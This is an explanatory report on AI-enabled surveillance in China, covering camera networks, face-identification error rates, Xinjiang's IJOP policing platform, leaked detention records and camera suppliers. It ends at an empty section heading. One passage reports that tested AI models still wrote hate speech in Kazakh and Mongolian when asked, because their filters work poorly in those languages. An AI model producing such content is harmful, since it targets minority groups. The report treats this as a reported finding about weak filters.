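# AI surveillance in China: the camera networks, Xinjiang and the social credit system

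## The camera networks Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The Chinese police run more surveillance cameras than the police of any other country. They built the network through a series of national programmes that began in 2003. The two most important are Skynet, which brought video surveillance to the cities, and Sharp Eyes, which from 2015 extended it to towns and villages and aimed to link the separate local networks. Part of the system now uses software that recognises faces, number plates and crowds. Local police authorities, called public security bureaus, buy most of the equipment, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the procurement notices (tenders and contract awards) that government offices publish.

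Writers on AI and political power usually turn to China first, because no other government has used AI on its own population so widely and with so few legal obstacles. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes AI as turning Chinese state control into a "precision instrument". *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson, 2020) raises the concern that other countries will imitate China, and counts at least 80 that have adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008.

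Arguments of this kind tend to rest on the claims that machines can watch everyone, that they pick out targets precisely, and that they replace the police, clerks and informers a ruler would otherwise need. All three claims are plausible, and official Chinese sources assert versions of them, which is a reason to treat them with care. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg wrote ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), the most detailed study of what Chinese authorities buy. They complain that commentary on the subject too often "mistakes official rhetoric for results".

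### Before the cameras

In its first decades, the People's Republic monitored its citizens without computers, through household registration and the work unit. Household registration tied people to a place of residence. The work unit provided housing and social services as well as wages, so few people could move or change jobs at will. It also kept a personal file on each member, to which colleagues and neighbours contributed information. These methods became much less effective after the economic reforms of the late 1970s, when people began to move around. Peterson writes that the 1989 protests and the arrival of the internet also led the leadership to want new tools, and she dates the shift from manual to technical methods to the early 1990s.

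Under grid management, a fairly recent manual method, officials divide a district into small cells and pay someone to know who lives in each. A former mayor of Guangzhou, quoted by ChinaFile, estimated that an administrator with 200 families would know the basic facts about each family in three months and could account for every member in six months.

The Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security launched in the early 2000s, is best known abroad for internet censorship, but it also gave the police population databases. According to state media, the ministry logged personal information on 96 per cent of citizens between 2003 and 2006. A 2021 OneZero article by Dave Gershgorn, carried on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how police used such databases to send officers when someone on a local watch list tried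 to book a bus, train or plane ticket. The police could target people this precisely without AI, using the identity number given at the ticket counter.

### Skynet, Pingyi and Sharp Eyes

The ministry's first national camera programme, Safe Cities, dates from 2003. Peterson and ChinaFile both date Skynet to 2005, but Ryan and colleagues put its launch in 2011. Skynet carries footage from main roads, checkpoints, schools and business districts to police command centres. Chinese media often describe it as a face recognition system. Peterson is sceptical because face recognition was rudimentary in 2005 and nobody has published a reliable count of the Skynet cameras that have it now.

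Pingyi, a rural county in Shandong province, has about a million people but, according to state media, only about 300 police officers. The county government began installing cameras in 2013 and had more than 28,500 by 2016, with at least six in even the smallest villages. The police could not watch all the footage, so the county shared it with residents, who could view live feeds through a box on their television and press a button to summon the police. According to CSET, residents used the system to report a collapsed manhole cover and a suspected pyramid scheme.

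The central government adopted this approach nationwide in 2015. The name Sharp Eyes comes from a Mao-era slogan, "the people have sharp eyes", which encouraged citizens to denounce one another. The Los Angeles Times article *China's new surveillance program aims to cut crime* (2018) describes a reporter's visit to Sichuan. Anxi village had a control room with 16 screens, paid staff to watch them, guards on motorcycles, volunteers, and loudspeakers on some cameras. In Shanghe, which had 90 households and eight cameras, the families took turns on patrol. An official in nearby Jiantai said that thefts of home-cured ham had fallen from about ten a year to five in 2016 and none in 2017. This is weak evidence about crime because the numbers are tiny and come from the officials in charge, and there is no comparison village. The visit does show that Sharp Eyes added many human watchers.

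The plan of May 2015 promised full video coverage of "key public areas" by 2020, but many accounts misstate this target by leaving out "key". Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015) and Shanghai Daily's *China to install video cameras in key public areas* both include the word, and ChinaFile's main study likewise gives 100 per cent of "key public spaces". Gershgorn's article gives 100 per cent of public spaces, and even ChinaFile omits "key" in a companion piece, *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*.

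Officials decide which places count as "key" and what it means to cover one. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a notice from Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, where officials took full coverage to mean 100 cameras per square kilometre, or more than 33,000 in all. They were trying to reach 30 per cent of that. Chicago, a heavily watched American city, had about 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018. Beijing's police announced in October 2015 that their cameras covered "every corner" of the capital, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing '100 Percent Covered' by Web of Surveillance Cameras* (2015). Four years later the city was still looking to buy a platform to combine footage from its departments.

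### How many cameras there are

Ryan and colleagues note that China publishes no comprehensive camera statistics. The figure that journalists repeat most, 176 million, comes from an estimate for 2016 by the market research firm IHS Markit and includes both public and private cameras. Gershgorn's figure of "more than 200 million" in 2021 also includes both. Figures for Skynet alone range from 20 million cameras, given by a magazine of the *People's Daily* in 2017, to 600 million, given by one report that Ryan and colleagues cite.

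Pingyi, the showcase county, had one camera for about every 35 residents. At that density, China's 1.4 billion people would have about 40 million cameras, so a figure of 600 million almost certainly includes cameras in shops, offices and homes, most of which the police cannot watch live. But authorities in Beijing and several provinces have sought platforms that send video from private cameras in hotels, schools and shops straight to the police.

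### How face identification works, and how often it errs

Face identification compares one face with a whole database to find out who it is. Verification, the method that unlocks a phone, checks a face against a single claimed identity and is much easier. Identification takes four steps:

1. Software detects the faces in a video frame and adjusts each to a standard size and position.
2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Its training makes the lists similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people.
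3. The system compares the new list with those in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It applies a threshold. A score above the threshold raises an alert.

No threshold removes all errors. The system misses wanted people if the police set it high, especially in bad light or behind masks, and flags strangers if they set it low. Chinese buyers know about this trade-off. ChinaFile found that a Party commission in the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou bought a system in 2019 that allows up to 999 watch lists, each with its own alarm threshold.

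Peterson reports that Chinese state media have claimed Skynet can scan the entire population in one second with 99.8 per cent accuracy. But Peterson also cites a vice-president of Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, who said that the technology could not run around the clock and that scanning more than 1,000 faces at a time would take a supercomputer. Peterson adds that old cameras retrofitted with the software give poorer images or slower responses.

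Computing power has grown since then, but faster computers do not solve the problem of errors. The claim does not define "accuracy". If, for example, it means that the system wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the people it scans, then scanning 1.4 billion faces would produce 2.8 million false alarms, each of which somebody would have to check.

Police seldom need to search a whole nation, so a smaller case is more instructive. On three occasions in April and May 2018 they used face identification to arrest wanted men at concerts by the pop star Jacky Cheung, in crowds of up to 60,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would produce 120 mistaken alerts in such a crowd. A good modern algorithm does far better on each comparison, but the length of the watch list works against it:

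expected false alarms = people scanned × faces on the list × false-match rate per comparison

With a false-match rate of one in a million and 10,000 faces on the watchlist, scanning a crowd of 60,000 produces about 600 false alarms. With 100 faces on the list, it produces about six. Face identification is therefore workable for finding a few people at a gate with good cameras and officers ready to respond, but false alarms increase as the watchlist or the crowd grows.

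SenseTime, another face recognition company, told the Los Angeles Times that its system had helped the Guangzhou police catch 800 suspects in a year. Without a count of the people officers stopped by mistake, such figures are weak evidence of how precise the Chinese systems are in practice.

### What the authorities bought

ChinaFile's study is the best available check on official claims, but it relies on procurement notices. The researchers could not report from inside China, so they searched the government's procurement website for notices that contained both a surveillance term and the name of a relevant buyer, such as a public security bureau. They found 76,375 notices from June 2004 to May 2020, of which 22,061 recorded a contract award. ChinaFile thinks most of its totals are undercounts, since some provinces post their notices less diligently than others. Only 176 of the notices came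 from Xinjiang, where the build-up was especially intense, and officials had probably deleted some. The notices also record only what an office wanted or bought, so they don't show whether the equipment was installed or worked.

The number of surveillance-related notices rose by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and in 2019 authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment. Contracts that mention Sharp Eyes totalled more than 14 billion renminbi (2.1 billion US dollars) between 2016 and 2020, or about ten renminbi per inhabitant. The number of contract awards that used the phrase "human face" rose from one in 2009 to about 470 in 2019.

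Most cameras, however, were ordinary ones. Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 in 2019 and listed five as suitable for face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple. Xiqiao, a town in Guangdong that was further along than most, planned 300 face recognition cameras on top of more than 1,100 others. In Yizhuang, a town that Global Times, a state newspaper, presents as a Sharp Eyes success, the count was 267 face recognition cameras and 2,243 ordinary high-definition ones. Any camera with a sharp enough image can feed the same software, so these proportions understate how many cameras could be used for face recognition, but they show where local officials chose to spend.

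The study's main finding is that coordination was "partial at best" and efficacy "uncertain". More than 8,500 state and Party offices appeared as buyers, each contracting separately. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and even a sophisticated tracking system could lose its target at the county line. The central government's 2015 plan had listed similar problems, including inadequate planning and unstandardised networks. Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at ASPI, warned ChinaFile against reading this as mere chaos. In her view, these are multi-year projects with a good deal of standardisation, and they can be effective long before they are complete.

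Fear of surveillance may also make the gaps matter less than they seem to. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people who know the state collects data on them become afraid and censor themselves. If so, a camera can have an effect even when nobody is watching the footage. This is plausible but hard to measure. Individual cases are also hard to trace. In February 2020 police found the lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had hidden for nearly two months without using a mobile phone, but outsiders could not tell whether face recognition had led the police to him. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch compared the search for such proof to looking for "a needle in the sea".

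### The people behind the screens

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, makes the fullest case that Chinese control rests on organised human labour rather than technology in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). The Communist Party can use its branches in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods to recruit informants and assign people to watch particular individuals. Pei extrapolates from scattered local figures to estimate that very roughly one per cent of the population are informants. The work is divided among the ordinary police, a fairly small political police and many bodies outside the police, which also prevents any single secret service from growing strong enough to threaten the leadership. Pei argues that cameras and databases were late additions that made an already working system more efficient.

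The history of Sharp Eyes fits Pei's argument well. Pingyi's cameras needed residents to watch the footage on their televisions, Anxi's needed paid monitors and motorcycle guards, and grid management is designed to rely on workers. The main objection is that technology changes how much each worker can do. Three hundred officers with 28,500 cameras and thousands of household viewers can notice things that 300 officers on foot cannot, and software that sorts the footage could later reduce the number of viewers needed. Pei's argument still holds if the scarce resource is people willing to knock on a door or report a neighbour, because cameras can do neither. It is weaker for tasks such as scanning video or issuing fines, which machines are taking over.

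### Developments up to 2026

Computer vision made reliable face recognition possible in the 2010s. The newer effort is to combine data from many sources and act on it quickly. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 100,000 bidding documents and found phone-tracking devices in wide use alongside the cameras. Late in 2022, crowds in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, and warned them at home. Police probably relied heavily on phone data, since the faces were covered. This is the strongest evidence outside Xinjiang that the combined system can find particular people.

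The policing chapter of the ASPI report describes the "city brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district, a control centre that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal violations. Western media reported in 2021 that it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. Townships have their own platforms below it. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang ordered one that the technology company Baidu was to build, with software to detect illegal parking and street selling and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathers. According to the police ministry's own newspaper, a similar system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive in 2020, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou's city brain and many public security bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for data analysis, dispatch and risk prediction. Ryan and colleagues caution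 that both the agencies and their vendors have a motive to exaggerate what these systems can do, and that some of the claims may be marketing or propaganda.

The same caution applies to claims made at the police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a camera from the company Tiandy that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people standing in front of it for about ten seconds. Tiandy put the accuracy above 90 per cent, and its evidence was a demonstration on its own stand. Vendors at the fair also said that their devices would save manpower while frontline officers are scarce. This shows that police forces want to replace labour, but not whether they have managed to. Tiandy's system would also watch the police and flag an officer who questions a suspect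 alone.

In Hong Kong, which has its own police and privacy law, the police switched on face recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. They have more than 10,000 cameras and plan to have 60,000 by 2028. The network's stated purposes include national security. These details come from a police statement in the *Global Times* article *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026). A small number of trained officers may use face recognition, with a supervisor's approval each time, and a human must review every result. The police will keep footage for up to 31 days and face data for up to 180 days. These limits are promises about a system that is a few weeks old.

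Mainland China tightened its written rules on public cameras and face recognition in 2025. A State Council regulation on public video systems, which took effect in April, forbids cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories and changing rooms, and bars using the systems to infringe on people's lawful rights. *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例*, a summary of the regulation by the European research project ReConnect China, notes that it also puts management of the systems under the Party's leadership. Rules on face recognition followed in June. A business may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work, and it must obtain separate consent where consent is its legal basis.

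Neither set of rules restrains the police in the same way. State bodies may consult and copy footage for law enforcement and emergencies within their legal powers. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, they can process data for their statutory duties without consent, for example when a public security bureau runs facial recognition against a watch list. They need not inform the person concerned if doing so would impede those duties. A shopping centre that scans its customers' faces, by contrast, now has to justify the practice to a regulator.

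## The police data platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in China's far northwest. It pools data on residents from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. In 2017 and 2018, officials put many of those people in camps.

Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, make up about 45 per cent of Xinjiang's population and Han Chinese about 42 per cent, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022). In July 2009 Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Urumqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). In May 2014 the government launched the Strike Hard Campaign,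 officially against violent terrorism. From late 2016 the authorities began to hold people without trial in political education camps, with up to a million held by credible estimates.

### Taking the app apart

In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), announced a government contract for a system that would predict terrorism from data on everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch described the resulting platform in February 2018, based on procurement documents. Early that year it also obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and a person who knew the app recognised screenshots of it. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered a version of the app dated 20 November 2017, and Human Rights Watch published the findings in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

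The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they saw forms, menus and source code but no data on actual residents. Some pages would not load, and for those they had only the code. They call the central system "largely a black box". The report is strong evidence of what officials had to collect and check, but much weaker evidence of how the central system chooses whom to flag.

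The app has three main functions. The first is collecting data. An official picks the setting from a menu, such as a home visit, the street or a political education camp, and enters details such as height, blood type and political affiliation. The system files them under the person's national identity number. Another page covers religion and activities abroad, and has a menu of 36 "person types" that the police watch closely. The people the app marks out include unauthorised preachers of the Quran, followers of Wahhabism (an ultra-conservative form of Islam), the families of suicide bombers, and people who don't socialise with their neighbours and often avoid using the front door. Human Rights Watch found that most of the criteria don't refer to religion or ethnicity, and concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang.

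The second function lets officials file reports on any person, vehicle, object or event they find suspicious, with a location, photographs and recordings.

In the third function, "investigative missions", the central system sends an official an alert about someone, and the official investigates and returns a form. Triggers include unusually high electricity use, a long stay abroad, a phone that has dropped off the network, and a relative with a new phone number. For electricity, the official chooses from explanations such as renovation, new appliances or being a farmer. For an identity card that has gone "off-grid", one listed explanation is that the holder is in political education, so the platform could apparently lose track of people because the state had detained them. Another is that the holder has left Xinjiang, from which Human Rights Watch infers that the platform may not be connected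 to police systems elsewhere in China.

Officials on a mission also record whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" network tools. Most are foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, but they also include virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic. No Chinese law makes it a crime to use them. A woman living abroad, whom the researchers call Inzhu, said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during a visit to Xinjiang. He told them the app had come with the phone, and they asked for the receipt, which she sent. Soon afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

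### One alert from start to finish

Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have had equipment that reads number plates, and drivers must swipe their identity cards before they can buy fuel. If a man fills up his brother's car, the platform receives the plate and card numbers and checks whether he is the registered owner. Because he is not, it sends an official an alert headed "mismatch between the person and the vehicle", along with the times and frequency of the visits to the petrol station.

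The official has to find out why. The researchers could not load the form for this alert, but its code includes a menu of reasons and a question about whether the incident is suspicious. In a similar form for cars stopped at checkpoints, the reasons include borrowing the car from family or friends, business use and an unfinished change of ownership. The matter may end there if the official accepts the explanation, but otherwise the case goes to the police to investigate further. An official who worked with the platform later told Human Rights Watch that in its early days, marking someone as suspicious was enough for the police and the village committee to take the person away.

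Computer vision reads the number plate, and the rest of the process is a database lookup and a decision by an official. Much of the platform appears to use simple conditions of the form "if a, then b". Human Rights Watch thought the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, but could not establish whether the central system also uses more advanced analysis.

James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese government documents at a US intelligence contractor, went much further, telling ICIJ that the platform was a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. There is little evidence for this. One of the documents he was asked to authenticate, an internal police bulletin from June 2017, refers to "harmful weights" and to tags that raise a person's risk level. This suggests that the platform scored people as well as applying single rules,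 but a clerk with a points table could calculate such a score. The same bulletin orders officials to visit homes and question people, which would be unnecessary if the software had replaced their judgment.

The first edition of the report on the app, published on 2 May 2019, wrongly stated that the app used technology from Face++, a brand of Megvii, to compare people's faces with their identity photographs. Megvii had already denied any relationship with the platform, and the report included the denial. On 27 May the company added that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code belonged to the log-in function and did not work. It published a correction and removed the company's name from its recommendations. The app does have a function that matches faces to identity photographs, which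 is verification rather than face identification.

### What a flag led to

The best figures on what happened to flagged people come from the China Cables, a set of classified documents that reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. Four of them are bulletins about the platform. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), an English translation, covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. In those seven days the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials recorded the following outcomes:

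| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The numbers contain small errors that barely change the shares. For example, the prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 200 more than the stated total. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials thought almost everyone flagged deserved detention. This is right only if officials also meant to detain the 5,508 people they were "temporarily unable" to hold. The wording suggests they did, but some of these people may not have been there to detain. The bulletin's list of problems includes people who had moved away and dead people whose documents somebody else was using.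 It also includes public officials and students, who were "difficult to handle".

Officials sent about 22 people to a camp for every one the police detained on criminal grounds. The share of flagged people sent to camps varied by prefecture: 75 per cent in Hotan, 68 per cent in Kashgar, 55 per cent in Aksu and 28 per cent in Kizilsu. The flagged populations may have differed, but it is more likely that local officials used the same platform in different ways. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, wrote by hand on the bulletin that the prefectures should examine people more intensively.

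Another bulletin, from 29 June 2017, shows how poor some of the criteria were. It concerns Zapya, an app for sharing files between nearby phones. The authorities had counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users in Xinjiang in about a year, or roughly one Uyghur in six. According to The Irish Times, they believed that 32 of these users had joined terrorist organisations. Even if they were right about all 32, that is one user in about 58,000, so an investigator who started from the use of Zapya would almost never find a terrorist.

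### The Aksu List

Human Rights Watch's news release *China* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture. The spreadsheet names more than 2,000 people whom the platform had flagged and officials had then sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Unlike the bulletins, which give totals, it gives reasons for individual detentions.

The authorities gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these people had committed, plotted or supported violence. About a fifth of this group had supposedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The others were related to someone who had, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. The remaining 90 per cent include a man who had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, a man who had not paid rent on his land, and a woman who in 2013 had travelled once to Kashgar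 and spent one night in Hotan. For some, the stated reason was that they were untrustworthy and born after the 1980s.

The platform flagged a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries", according to her entry on the list. She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry records their length to the second. Researchers rang the number and reached her sister. The sister said police had interrogated Ms. T at about the time of the detention date on the list, and had asked specifically about the sister because she lived abroad. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. She believes this is forced labour, since Ms. T had been training for another career.

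Her account is also among the best evidence that the list is genuine, because a forger would have had to know about the calls. The spreadsheet came from an anonymous source through Radio Free Asia, so Human Rights Watch tested it in several other ways. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as immediate relatives. Researchers found 14 of its 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat, mostly under profiles that fitted Uyghurs from Aksu. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on the Supreme People's Court's public blacklist of judgment defaulters. Videos from the same source carried coordinates inside a known camp. A search of published court verdicts for 20 people with listed crimes found nothing, but that database is far from complete. Together, these checks are good evidence that the list is genuine, but it covers only people whom officials detained, so it cannot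 show how many others they investigated and did not detain.

A similar file, the Karakax List, dates from around June 2019 and concerns people detained because they had relatives abroad. Officials used it to assess whether each person should stay in detention, and it mentions the platform repeatedly. The platform thus helped officials decide on releases as well as detentions.

### Quotas and unchecked forms

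An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that the authorities had at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or took part in riots. Then, the official said, every locality received a quota for arrests. To fill it, officials began to detain people "randomly", including drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. When the camps were full, the authorities built new ones.

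After the early period, officials doing checks for the platform rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields and gone nowhere. When he said yes, they filled in the form and left. One official said that they could not have finished all their checks if they had taken each one seriously, and that everyone wanted to quit.

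This account comes from one anonymous witness, but the June 2017 bulletin supports part of it, criticising "mediocre handling" and neglected checks. The testimony casts doubt on the authorities' claim that the platform let them target criminals "with precision", because quotas fix the number of detentions before anyone has looked at the evidence, and forms filled in by rote give the platform false information about the people it tracks. If the account is typical, the platform produced more names than officials could investigate properly, and political pressure determined how many people they detained.

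The app scores officials on how they carry out their tasks and logs their location when they submit information, so its designers seem to have expected some slack work. Officials had reason to fear detention as well as a bad score, because the Strike Hard Campaign also detained officials whom the authorities thought disloyal. Those from ethnic minorities were especially exposed. According to Human Rights Watch, the regional authorities have sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor residents since 2014. This fits Minxin Pei's argument that Chinese surveillance depends on people organised to carry it out, though the platform also gave superiors a new way to put pressure on them.

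### The government's defence and the UN assessment

The Chinese government denies that it ran detention camps. Its embassy in London told the Guardian, a partner of ICIJ, that the leaked documents were "pure fabrication and fake news". The embassy described the camps as vocational centres for preventing terrorism, where trainees learned Mandarin, law and job skills, kept their personal freedom and could go home regularly. It said terrorists had killed thousands of innocent people in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and that there had been no attack in the three years since the measures began. In a 2019 policy paper, the government said that since 2014 it had arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices.

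The violence before 2017 was real, and a government has a duty to respond to it. Outsiders cannot check the official count, because the state controls information about incidents in Xinjiang. Even if attacks did stop, this would not show that the platform identified the right people, because locking up a large part of the adult population could stop attacks even if the police chose people indiscriminately. The claim that trainees were free is harder to defend, because a classified manual for the camps from November 2017, also among the China Cables, requires double-locked dormitory doors, video surveillance, measures to prevent escapes and a minimum stay of one year.

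The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its assessment on 31 August 2022. It had interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region. It also relied heavily on the government's own laws, statistics and policy papers. OHCHR judged several of the leaked documents "highly likely to be authentic", but did not use any of them as the only source for a finding. The office, which is not a court, concluded that the treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (Radio Free Asia, *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*, 2022).

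China's mission to the UN called the assessment an "illegal document" and a product of Western "coercive diplomacy" (Zhang, 2022, *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'*). It argued that the UN human rights office had neither authorisation from the Human Rights Council nor China's consent. The office bases its work on a General Assembly resolution that defines the High Commissioner's mandate. It had asked China for specific information in March 2021 and received no formal response. The government did comment on the finished text, and the office published those comments as an annex.

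### The platform since 2020

Most of the public evidence on the IJOP dates from 2016 to 2020, and outsiders know little about how the police use it today. By 2019 officials were using its data for more than detention. Human Rights Watch cites government reports that they used it to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to select "politically reliable" people in Turpan for transfer to factories elsewhere in China.

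The model may have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 records that CETC built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for 281 million renminbi (about 43 million US dollars). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch calls this preliminary evidence and does not know how the police use the system.

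In October 2025 the American company OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user who was probably connected to a Chinese government body. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the user wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The user asked only for a proposal, though some retellings may give the impression that ChatGPT tracked Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the tool would use or whether any government body had used it. Chinese police have long matched ticket purchases against watch lists. The case suggests that someone close to the government still treats a connection with Uyghurs as something for the police to track.

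China's legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Wei's comparison of drafts (*Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, 2026). The law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to teach children ideas that harm ethnic unity. Gerald Roche, an anthropologist at La Trobe University in Australia, argues that it mostly codifies existing practices (*Anthropologist Gerald Roche on China's New Ethnic Unity Law*, Domino Theory).

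*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that the state will need AI to enforce rules this broad. The law's text gives this some support. Article 31 mentions AI by name and includes a duty to delete and report content, and Article 52 requires local governments to strengthen early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards". But the paper's claim that the state "will have adjusted" its surveillance systems to the law is conjecture, based on what the law requires and what the police already own. The paper's most direct evidence points to a weakness in AI companies' filters, which work poorly in some of the languages most relevant to the law. The models tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. Eight UN human rights experts wrote to Beijing about the law in April 2026, but none of the concerns they raised was about AI.

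## The companies that supply the technology

Chinese police forces buy their surveillance systems from several kinds of companies. Manufacturers make the cameras, recorders and chips, and software firms write the face recognition programs. Distributors and telecom operators assemble the systems, win the local contracts and often run the finished networks. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, grew out of the state group CETC, which built the IJOP. SenseTime and Megvii started by making face recognition software. All three have worked for the police, but the evidence of work in Xinjiang is much stronger for Hikvision than for the other two.

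### Hikvision and CETC

CETC grew out of the military laboratories that helped build China's first nuclear bomb. Hikvision came out of its No. 52 Research Institute in 2001. Conor Healy's *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, a 2022 white paper from the American surveillance research outlet IPVM, cites financial filings in which Hikvision describes itself as state-controlled. Hikvision's chairman, Chen Zongnian, also directed the institute. The state held about 42 per cent of the company's shares, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras for surveillance system*.

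In 2017 Hikvision signed five contracts with authorities in Xinjiang, together worth 1.86 billion renminbi (about 275 million US dollars). It agreed to design, build and finance the systems and then run them for years. In Moyu, the county of the Karakax List, the contract covered about 35,000 cameras, face recognition at all 967 mosques and the surveillance system of a political education camp, and was due to run until 2035. The contract for Pishan county, which also included a camp, was due to run until 2040. There is little doubt that Hikvision took on this work, because Healy links to the original contract documents and the company lists the projects in its accounts.

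Moyu county could not pay for the system from its own revenue. Space War's *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state* reports that in the first ten months of 2017 the county spent more than three times its total revenue on public security. It offered Hikvision an eight per cent annual return, which it hoped to fund with traffic fines from the new cameras.

Hikvision also won a contract in 2017 to supply the IJOP. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* describes Hikvision as "helping build" the platform. Neither the contract nor this description shows that Hikvision had any part in deciding whom the platform would flag.

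Leaked police documents are better evidence of how officers used the cameras. The Xinjiang Police Files, which 14 media organisations received in May 2022, include photographs of detainees and security guidelines from the camps. IPVM analysed the files and concluded that Hikvision cameras were deeply integrated into a programme for tracking and detaining Uyghurs, according to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022). A former detainee, Ovalbek Turdakun, told IPVM that guards watched him and his 22 cellmates through Hikvision cameras and gave orders through an attached speaker. He said prisoners had to ask the camera for permission to use the toilet.

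Healy goes further and argues that the mosque cameras led directly to detentions. He infers this from the contracts and the known grounds for detention, not from a case in which a mosque camera led the police to someone. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Hikvision installed and ran the systems.

Hikvision says that it respects human rights, but its more specific replies have been less convincing. In 2020 IPVM found a map on the company's website showing a research centre in Urumqi. It also found job advertisements, open only to Han applicants, for work at a base of the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Hikvision deleted the map and said that it had no research institute in Xinjiang and that the jobs served commercial customers, but one advertisement sought an engineer to design "large-scale safe city projects". In December 2024 Hikvision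 told investors that it had ended the five Xinjiang contracts, long before most of them were due to expire.

### SenseTime and Megvii

ChinaFile found SenseTime and Megvii among the makers named in police procurement notices, and SenseTime has publicised its work for the Guangzhou police. SenseTime's clearest link to Xinjiang is a joint venture it formed in 2017 with Leon Technology, a surveillance contractor in the region. SenseTime sold its stake in 2019.

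The best-known evidence against Megvii was the Face++ code in the IJOP app, but that code turned out not to work. Megvii did have business in Xinjiang, though. When the US government put it on the Entity List in October 2019, the company objected that the region had provided only about one per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. Neither firm has a known Xinjiang project comparable to Hikvision's in Moyu.

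### Software that labels faces as Uyghur

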